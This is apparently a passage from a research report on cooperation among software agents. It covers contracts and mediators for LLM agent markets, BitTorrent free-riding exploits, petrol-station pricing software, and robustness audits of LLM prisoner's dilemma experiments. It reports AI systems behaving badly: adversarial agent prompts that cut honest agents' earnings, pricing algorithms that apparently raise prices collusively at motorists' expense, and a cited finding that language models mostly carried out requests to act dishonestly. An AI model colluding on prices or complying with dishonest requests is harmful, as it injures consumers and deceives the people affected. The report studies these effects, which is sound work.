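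If the log is accurate, a contract should keep accidental defections from provoking retaliation. Under the 2-point penalty, an assistant that defects by mistake gets 1 point instead of 2, while its partner still gets 2 and has no loss to retaliate for. Tewolde and colleagues did not test this, because their games had no errors.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested how well such arrangements withstand attack. Their simulated market had 18 agents, all using DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one good and needed two others, and it could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen gradually added as many as 16 hostile agents over 200 rounds. Mediation held up best of the eight sets of rules they compared. They then developed six versions of a prompt for more capable attackers. The most damaging version cut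 the honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but trade continued. However, the simulation itself ran the mediator, so the attackers could not bribe or impersonate it.

Contracts also have to specify what counts as a breach. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents negotiate their own terms in a board game where each often needed the other's chips to reach its goal. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, both agents approved it, and software then transferred the chips. An agent that couldn't hand over the chips it owed scored zero. In another version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve on ordinary trading. If the terms stay in ordinary language, the agents don't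 have to formalise them, but both then depend on how the judge interprets them. Companies with opposing interests would first have to agree on a judge.

Repeated play needs no mediator, judge or collector of payments, so agents can use it even when they have no authority in common. Sellers who want to keep prices high normally lack such an authority, because a court would not enforce their agreement. Software that transfers payments automatically could enforce it instead.

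## Observations of deployed programs

BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files over the internet, has relied on repeated play since the early 2000s. Each user's program selects which other programs to send data to based on what they have recently sent it. Bram Cohen, who designed the system, called this rule a variant of tit-for-tat.

### How BitTorrent rewards uploading

BitTorrent has the people downloading a file send pieces of it to one another, so the publisher doesn't have to send out every copy itself, as it would from an ordinary web server. The system cuts the file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte (Cohen, 2003, *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*). A server called a tracker gives each newcomer a random list of other users in the swarm, the group downloading the same file.

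Users can only download what others upload. Uploading uses bandwidth that a user may need for something else, so users are tempted to free-ride, or download without uploading. If everyone does this, downloads slow to whatever the original publisher can supply. Users in a swarm therefore face a social dilemma with hundreds of players. But unlike an agent in a public goods game, a BitTorrent program chooses whom to upload to, so it can refuse a free-rider without hurting anyone else.

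The program follows three steps:

1. Every ten seconds, it compares how fast the other programs have been sending it data, using an average over roughly the last 20 seconds.
2. It uploads to the fastest few and refuses the rest for the time being. By default it serves four programs at once.
3. It gives one place to a program regardless of what that program has sent, and every 30 seconds it passes this place on to another.

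Cohen calls the third step an "optimistic unchoke" and compares it to tit-for-tat's cooperation in the first round. Without it, a program could never test whether a stranger would be a better partner than its current ones. Newcomers could not earn a place because they have no pieces to offer. Thirty seconds is long enough for the stranger to start sending data back.

The rule has a short memory because Cohen's earlier versions, which kept long-term totals of what each partner had given and received, worked badly. The value of a connection changes too quickly for old totals to be useful. The BitTorrent program can also recover when its partners drop it. If a minute passes without a piece from a partner, it stops uploading to that partner except as a free trial. This often leaves several trials running at once, so it finds new partners sooner. Unlike two tit-for-tat players who can only play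 each other, it can escape a cycle of retaliation by switching partners.

Reciprocity ends when a user has the whole file, because other users have nothing left to offer them. Many users stop uploading at that point. The standard program keeps uploading until the user closes the window, and users who leave it open are called seeds.

### Programs that never upload

Cooperating with new partners before they reciprocate also helps free-riders. Against tit-for-tat, a player that always defects gains only in the first round, which matters little in a long game between two players. In a large swarm, a free-rider can collect this first-round gain from hundreds of partners without needing a second round with any of them.

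Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, built a program that uploads nothing, requests more peer addresses from the tracker every 15 seconds, and connects to every peer it finds. The normal program in their tests connected to at most 50 peers. They ran the two side by side once in each of 15 public swarms, and the free-rider finished downloading first in 12. The other three swarms were small and had few seeds.

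The researchers then set up swarms of about 300 programs on a research network. All the programs had the same connection speed, and the honest ones stayed on as seeds after finishing. These are the average download times for a 12-megabyte file:

| Share of free-riders | Free-riders | Honest programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 741 seconds |
| 10% | 823 seconds | 872 seconds |
| 40% | 1,299 seconds | 1,290 seconds |
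| 60% | 1,720 seconds | 1,581 seconds |

Free-riders downloaded faster than honest programs when free-riders were rare, and slower when they were common. Sirivianos and colleagues explain that when there are many free-riders, each gets fewer free trials, while the honest programs find each other and trade. If users copied whichever program was faster, free-riding would spread to about 40% of the swarm and then stop. At that point, downloads would take about 1,300 seconds, 75% longer than if everyone uploaded. This estimate is based only on speed, so users who also value the upload capacity they save would have a reason to free-ride even above 40%.

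*Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, by Locher, Moor and colleagues, presents BitThief, a program that gets high download speeds without contributing any real data. It does so even in swarms that have no seeds, where all the data comes from peers that are still downloading.

One remedy is to limit how much a program gives without return. In *Incentives in BitTorrent Induce Free Riding*, Jun and Ahamad analyse BitTorrent as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and propose a program that drops the free trials and keeps uploading to a partner until it has given a fixed amount more than it has received. This punishes free-riders more heavily but slows the average download. Designers face much the same choice with generous tit-for-tat, where more forgiveness helps both honest partners and defectors.

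### Giving just enough

A user can also exploit the rule while still uploading. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), Piatek, Isdal and colleagues looked for the smallest contribution that still earns a place among a partner's fastest few. They modeled the system using BitTorrent users' connection speeds, which they estimated from a sample of about 300,000 internet addresses. In the model, a program sending 100 kilobytes a second to each partner could cut this to 15 and lose only about 1% of its chance of getting data back. A further cut to 10 would reduce the chance by roughly 40%.

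The program BitTyrant searches for the smallest upload offer that each partner will reciprocate. If a partner has reciprocated for three rounds, BitTyrant lowers its offer to that partner by 10%. If the partner fails to reciprocate, it raises the offer by 20%. It serves partners in order of how much data they return per byte uploaded, highest first, until it has used up its upload capacity.

Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and a popular standard program side by side in 114 real swarms, with the same upload limit. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads were at least twice as fast.

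In further tests on 350 machines, every user ran BitTyrant. When users with fast connections gave away upload capacity that no longer improved their own downloads, downloads were faster than with the standard program, because fast users found enough partners sooner. When they held that capacity back, a slow user's average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds, and even a user with 100 kilobytes a second of upload capacity waited 190 seconds instead of 108.

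Newcomers also fared worse with BitTyrant, since it favours partners that already send data quickly. Piatek and colleagues considered bringing back the free trials but doubted that selfish users would have any reason to offer them. Helping strangers is therefore a separate social dilemma, because every swarm needs someone to do it and each user would rather leave it to the others.

Piatek and colleagues conclude that most of BitTorrent's performance came from a small minority of fast users who gave more than the rule required. They believe the system worked because most people used the software without modifying it. Three programs accounted for 82% of the users they observed, so a few developers had in effect chosen the strategy for most users. David Hales and Simon Patarin had proposed that swarms with many generous members outlast selfish ones, in which case a few cheats would do little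 damage.

BitTyrant was released publicly partly to test such claims. A 2010 paper on RatFish, a proposed replacement for BitTorrent, found that BitTorrent still gave better service to programs that cheat, even though tools for exploiting this weakness had already been published.

### Tit-for-tat or an auction

*BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues, 2008) argues that BitTorrent never played tit-for-tat. In the paper's model, each program auctions its upload capacity. The other programs bid by sending data, and the highest bidders win equal shares.

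Suppose a program has four places, three for the fastest partners and one for a free trial. Five partners have sent it data at the speeds below. The last column gives each partner's share if the program instead divides its capacity in proportion to what each partner sent, as Levin and colleagues propose.

| Partner | Kilobytes a second sent | Share under BitTorrent's rule | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
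| A | 50 | 25% | 42% |
| B | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| C | 20 | 25% | 17% |
| D | 15 | 0%, unless it gets the trial | 13% |
| E | 5 | 0%, unless it gets the trial | 4% |

A sends more than twice as much as C but gets the same share. If A cut its speed to 16, it would still come third and get 25%. A patient player does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating in every round, but the best reply to this rule is to send slightly more than the highest loser, as BitTyrant tries to do. D cooperated but got nothing only because others sent more, which also would not happen under tit-for-tat.

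With proportional shares, A's reduction from 50 to 16 would lower its share from 42% to 19%. Levin and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by manipulating this rule in their model. In their experiments, it produced faster downloads against standard programs and BitTyrant.

The two sides hardly disagree about what the software does. According to Levin and colleagues, Cohen deliberately weakened strict tit-for-tat because it hurt performance too much. But it still matters whether we call BitTorrent's rule tit-for-tat or an auction. We can't use Axelrod's tournaments or the thresholds for tit-for-tat to judge whether the rule is stable, because the most profitable way to depart from it is to cooperate a little less, which the prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow. I think the auction is the better description, since it predicts how BitTyrant succeeds.

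### Petrol stations with pricing software

Cooperation between BitTorrent programs gives their users faster downloads, but motorists pay more when two petrol stations cooperate by keeping prices high. The law treats such collusion as a serious harm. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) cites the US Supreme Court's description of collusion as "the supreme evil of antitrust".

German petrol stations operate under almost perfect monitoring. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a public agency, which passes the prices on to websites and apps. The rule was meant to help motorists find cheap petrol, but competitors' software can read the same data. A station that undercuts its rival gains customers only until the rival responds, so software that responds within minutes makes undercutting less profitable.

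Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Their 2021 working paper covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers measured each station's margin, which is its pre-tax price minus the wholesale price.

Stations do not disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to the weather. They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met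 this test, and most of the changes dated from the summer of 2017.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by its headquarters, which should have little to do with the quality of one local manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The working paper used three habits instead of four to identify adopters, which classified 30% of stations as adopters and gave a 9% increase in margins, so the size of the effect depends on how one identifies adopters.

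The local results are more informative. These are from the working paper:

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The published study finds the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had raised margins merely by predicting demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. Average prices rose by 4 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted it, or €2 for a 50-litre tank.

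The timing and pattern of responses also suggest cooperation. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, as one might expect if the programs needed time to learn. By then, a station was more likely than before to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. A program that responds to every cut immediately removes most of the gain from cutting, much as tit-for-tat does.

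### What the prices cannot reveal

Assad and colleagues had the stations' prices but not the programs that set them, so they could not tell whether two rivals used the same software. One supplier, a2i Systems, told them it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its product was available there. The published description of a2i's method doesn't mention deliberate experimenting with prices, which Q-learning programs use to discover collusive strategies. The year's delay is consistent with learning to collude, but nobody outside the companies could check whether the programs had done so.

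High margins also have other possible explanations. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, without sellers having to punish past price cuts. The German data partly fit this explanation, which also involves programs that respond quickly to each other. The one-year delay is harder to explain this way, because a fixed rule should affect prices as soon as both stations start using it.

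Some of the matching might have come from an older Shell policy. Since 2015, the company had promised loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. But the main results did not change when the researchers left out Shell stations, or stations that compete directly with them.

Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition laws target communication between sellers, so a station that independently buys pricing software would not break them, even if prices then rise as they would in a cartel. They suggest that authorities could run a program through simulated markets and flag it if it punishes price cuts. Such a test should also include price increases. Many of the simulated Q-learning sellers lowered their prices after either a cut or an increase, so lowering prices after a cut is not enough to identify a punishment.

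### One program for many sellers

Competitors can also delegate pricing to a common supplier. Fisher (2025) lists US lawsuits over rental housing, hotels and health insurance reimbursements. The plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a pricing company their private data and accepted the prices it recommended. In the housing and hotel cases, they say that this led to higher prices and more empty units.

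If the allegations are right, the software company acts much like a mediator, and cooperation doesn't depend on each seller's program detecting and punishing price cuts. A landlord could still reject a recommendation and undercut the others, so the arrangement works only if landlords have some reason to comply. They may comply out of inertia. A supplier of petrol-pricing software, quoted in the working paper by Assad and colleagues, reports that 80 to 90% of station owners don't change its default operation.

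The distinction matters for the German results too. If both stations in a town used the same product, the higher margins might come from one company's program setting both prices. If they used different products, two separate conditional rules must have jointly produced the high prices, a situation closer to the repeated games in this report.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

Conditional rules can also push prices up when nobody gains from it. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (April 2011), describes Amazon's listings for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon had 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91.

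Eisen followed the two prices and worked out the sellers' rules, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* reproduces. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

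an increase of about 27% a day. At that rate, prices double roughly every three days.

Each rule makes sense on its own. By charging slightly less than its competitor, profnath could expect to attract buyers looking for the lowest price. Eisen's preferred explanation for the other rule is that bordeebook didn't have a copy and relied on its better customer ratings to make a sale. After a sale, it would have to buy the book from profnath, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

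The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. As Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* recounts, someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program followed automatically, to $134.97. The rules themselves would have started the climb again if both sellers had left them running:

| Day | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
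| Reset | $106.23 | $134.97 |
| 1 | $134.74 | $171.20 |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.15 |
| 51 | about $19.6 million | about $24.9 million |

The episode was a feedback failure, in which each program's output became the other's input and nothing limited the result. The sellers did not face a social dilemma, where both would have profited from the high price and each would have been tempted to undercut it. Neither could expect to sell a textbook for millions of dollars, and profnath was already undercutting its rival every day. Still, an observer who saw only the two price series might have suspected collusion, since the prices rose together and each seller responded to the other.

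Two tit-for-tat players that take turns retaliating after a mistake are also in a feedback loop, but each can only cooperate or defect, so the damage per round cannot grow. A price can keep rising unless a programmer sets a maximum. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, the two prices would have settled at $200 and $199.66.

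## Tests of whether game results carry over to real multi-agent systems

We have records of how BitTorrent programs interacted with each other in real use, and of how petrol stations did. Most of the evidence on language-model agents comes from games, so its value depends on how well the results carry over to real systems. Researchers have tested this by changing details that should make no difference and by comparing models with people. We can also check which assumptions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma hold in real systems.

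### One character in three layouts

In May 2026, Ye, Cao and colleagues reported tests of four models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They published a fuller analysis in October as *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. The prompt described each model as a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table. The models played against four fixed programs (tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and random moves) and against copies of themselves with the same prompt.

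Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of moves with the prose description, about 97% with the table and 23% with the list. The list's wording differs slightly from the prose, since it includes "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate instruction, but the table contains the same words as the list. Changing the layout from table to list therefore had as large an effect as some of the one-sentence instructions in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

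The next table gives the size of the change in percentage points. For the fixed programs, it is an average over the four opponents.

| Model | Prose or list, fixed programs | Prose or list, copy | Prose or table, fixed programs | Prose or table, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

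For three of the four models, the difference between the prose and list prompts was larger when the model played a copy of itself than when it played the fixed programs. One likely reason is that both copies had the new prompt and could respond to each other's extra defections, whereas three of the four fixed programs never respond to the other player's moves. But for GPT-5.2, playing a copy almost removed the difference between prose and table, so interaction doesn't always amplify the effect of a prompt change.

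With the table, GPT-5.2 also played differently against two cooperative opponents. In the May audit, it earned 2.00 points a round more against always cooperate with the table than with the prose. This is the largest gap possible (5 instead of 3), so with the table it must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Yet it almost always cooperated with a copy of itself. It had seen no moves before the first round, so something else in the two match-ups must have affected its choice.

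Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Describing the moves as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 by 19 points, but no change in the game's description changed any other model's cooperation by more than 9 points. Showing past rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without totals, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models.

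Studies of the same model can also disagree. Pal and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B played much like generous tit-for-tat. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, the model cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22% after its opponent defected. That study pooled several games and announced their length, and either choice may explain the difference.

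Ye and colleagues answer the objection that every research method is sensitive to its settings. They say that other fields have standard checks for this sensitivity, and that simulations with language models need their own. A company can run such checks on its own agent, but it can't check a partner's agent without knowing the partner's prompt.

### The same game with larger numbers

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs by the same number. The thresholds for δ are ratios of payoff differences, so this scaling doesn't change them, and game theory predicts no effect on cooperation.

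Pairs of copies played ten rounds with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 in place of payoffs. The researchers multiplied these by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages. These are the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
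| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The largest changes came at factors of 1 or below. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15 points. Each model's sensitivity to the factor also differed about twofold between languages. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise a reward, so this contradiction may be the cause rather than the language.

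The researchers also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale, and the difference for Qwen averaged 68 points at the larger scales. The prompt called defection Option A and cooperation Option B. A model that mistook Option A for cooperation could produce this pattern, and Mistral made that mistake in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiment. Han and colleagues confirmed that the penalties matched the moves, but they did not test whether the models understood the game.

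The models' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, which is a poor fit for a conditional strategy. The researchers matched each game to the closest of four standard rules, but about 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not fit that rule exactly. Using copies also limits what such tests can reveal, because, as *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out, copies that respond to incentives can produce the same moves as copies that follow a fixed habit.

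### Groups that resemble people and agents that do not

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (June 2026) repeated an earlier human experiment with language models as the players. In each round, every player chose one move to play against all its neighbours in a network. The payoffs were 10 for defecting against a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with Llama 4, whose average was closest to the human average.

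| Network | People's average cooperation | Spread between people | Models' average cooperation | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, four neighbours each | 37% | 17 points | 29% | 7 points |
| Uneven, 2 to 16 neighbours | 41% | 16 points | 31% | 15 points |

(The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates.)

Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. The group averages were roughly similar, though this is weaker evidence because the model was chosen as the best of nine. But on the grid, the agents were much more like one another than the people were.

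The agents also followed different rules from people. The researchers measured how likely a player who had just cooperated was to cooperate again, depending on the share of neighbours who had cooperated. On the grid, the agents' probabilities differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the gap to 25 points. A designer therefore can't predict how a group's members will react to a defection just from knowing that the group cooperates at a human-like rate.

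### Unknown payoffs and moves without labels

In the standard game, each agent knows both players' payoffs. A travel assistant can count the answers it gets from the web service, but it doesn't know how much another company gains from a fifth answer. Suppose it assumes the other company's temptation payoff T is 5 and plays grim, which would deter defection if δ is at least 1/2. If T is really 10, the threshold is (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78, so the other company gains by defecting at δ = 0.7.

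*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents can approach a Nash equilibrium even if they see only their own noisy payoffs. One condition is that each agent starts with a list of possible payoffs and opponent strategies that includes the true ones. But the equilibrium could be mutual defection. Unknown payoffs therefore mostly hurt cooperation, because an agent can't tell how much punishment is enough to deter defection.

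The game also has two moves, and both players know which one is defection. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) notes that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree in longer interactions, so researchers have to choose cut-off points. Two companies may choose different cut-offs. Suppose A counts more than ten requests a minute as defection, B counts more than twelve, and B sends eleven when it means to cooperate. A then sees a defection every round and retaliates, which looks unprovoked to B.

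If both play generous tit-for-tat and forgive a third of defections, A soon cooperates in a third of rounds and B in five ninths. Neither has made a mistake, yet they cooperate far less than two such players who make errors 1% of the time. Forgiveness works badly here because the disagreement recurs every round.

Actions that vary by degree can also help, since an agent can respond to a small excess with a small cut in its own cooperation. Real actions also take time, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that a player can react while the other's action is still under way. This leaves a defector less time to profit. Cooperation suffers when actions aren't labeled as cooperation or defection, but a web service could provide that label by publishing a request limit.

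### Unreliable records and temporary identities

Software can keep exact logs, and an accurate public record helps agents cooperate, as it probably did for the German petrol stations. But an agent may rely on another agent for its information, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that spread when one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid. If a monitoring agent wrongly reports that A flooded the web service, every assistant that reads the report may punish A, which has no reason to accept the punishment. A false record does more damage to cooperation when more agents rely on it. A longer record isn't necessarily better either, as *The Memory Curse* found with histories of up to 80 rounds.

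A record of an agent's behavior is useful only if it stays attached to that agent. An agent that can open a new account after every defection escapes retaliation. If strangers always start by cooperating, it earns 5 points a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. In the human data that *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses, people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. Models may not respond to a change of partner as people do, but temporary identities remove the threat of retaliation that conditional strategies need. A marketplace could restore some of that threat by tying each account to a registered company.

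### Copies that succeed and fail together

Two companies may build their agents on the same model, whereas the theory treats players as separate decision-makers. An agent that knows it shares a model with its partner has partial information about the partner's program, which can support cooperation even in a single round. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that knew they shared a model but could not communicate. In most types of two-player game, several models scored above the Nash equilibrium, especially when the copies needed to choose the same action.

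Open models did worse when two copies of the same model needed to choose different actions. For example, if two travel assistants both wait five seconds before retrying a request, their requests collide again. Most models also did poorly in larger teams.

Telling a model that it is playing against itself can make it more or less cooperative, depending on its other instructions. In the first experiment of *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), being told this led most models to contribute less to a shared pool when the prompt also told them to serve the group, and more when it told them to be selfish.

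Copies also make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents using the same model. With a correlation of ρ, N forecasters are worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.5. Using different models may help less than expected, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

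Shared mistakes change which rule recovers best. Suppose two assistants misread the same vague error message, and each concludes that the other has defected. Two tit-for-tat players would both defect from the next round on, earning 1 each per round. If only one had made the mistake, they would average 2.5 each per round. Two win-stay, lose-shift players would resume cooperation after one round of mutual defection, sooner than after a mistake by one player. Using the same model can therefore make a breakdown worse if the agents' rule has no way to restart cooperation, even though it helps them begin to cooperate.

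### Partners that change without notice

The theory mostly assumes that an agent keeps the same rule, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found cooperation rates of 50% for GPT-4o Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's models moved the other way, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. (The paper warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see 33 times as much defection. By its own figures, defection would rise from 50% to 94%, which is less than double.)

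New model versions don't always differ this much. Zúñiga Bolívar's *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which studied strategies written as code, found that the tendency to cooperate persisted in newer models.

An agent may also change while its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was clear in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs, and the researchers attribute the change to an unannounced update. This is a single case, and GPT-4o was judging another agent's work rather than playing a game.

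An update to an agent can help cooperation, for instance by fixing retry code that caused accidental defections. But an unannounced change hurts cooperation because partners keep responding to the old rule. An agent that has learned that its partner forgives occasional mistakes may have no reason to prevent them until the partner's new version retaliates. A program such as DBS can detect the change from the partner's moves, but only after several rounds.

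### Agents that act for someone else

In the game, the player that chooses a move also receives the payoff. An AI agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the user may each want something different, and retaliation deters less when one of them makes the decision and the others bear the loss. Suppose a developer sets the travel assistant to flood the web service by default. When other assistants retaliate, the travel company and its customers get slower answers. If they never connect the delay with the setting, the retaliation gives the developer no reason to change it.

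Delegation may also make deception easier. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites a finding by Köbis and colleagues that language models carried out 79 to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, while people acting as agents carried out 42%. Delegation can help in other cases, because a developer whose agents often meet each other has a reason to make them cooperate.

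Finally, an agent may not pursue anybody's interests well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten copies of the same model had 20 rounds to complete tasks, and no agent could gain by withholding help. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. A payoff table therefore can't explain why the agents fell short.

### The case for simple games

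Simple games are useful because they leave out many of the things that complicate real systems. If an agent in a real marketplace stops cooperating, it may have misread a log, received a new instruction or calculated that it would gain by defecting. In a game with a fixed prompt and a known opponent, researchers can change one of these factors at a time and compare models on the same problem. For example, Han and colleagues could treat any effect of the payoff scale as a departure from theory because the theory predicted none.

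*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, argues that when all players in a game share the same goal, nobody has a reason to defect, so a failure must come from poor coordination. The survey also reports that in Overcooked, a cooking game, programs trained by reinforcement learning did much worse with unfamiliar partners, while language models without special training did not.

Researchers can also work back from a complex system to a payoff table. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* does this by choosing cooperative and uncooperative versions of each agent, letting every pairing play, and calculating the average long-run payoffs. Researchers can then use these averages as T, R, P and S and check whether they form a social dilemma. The travel company could do the same in a test copy of the web service, with one version of its assistant that paces its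 requests and one that floods the service. The result would depend on the request rate the company counted as flooding, so it would need to repeat the test with different limits.
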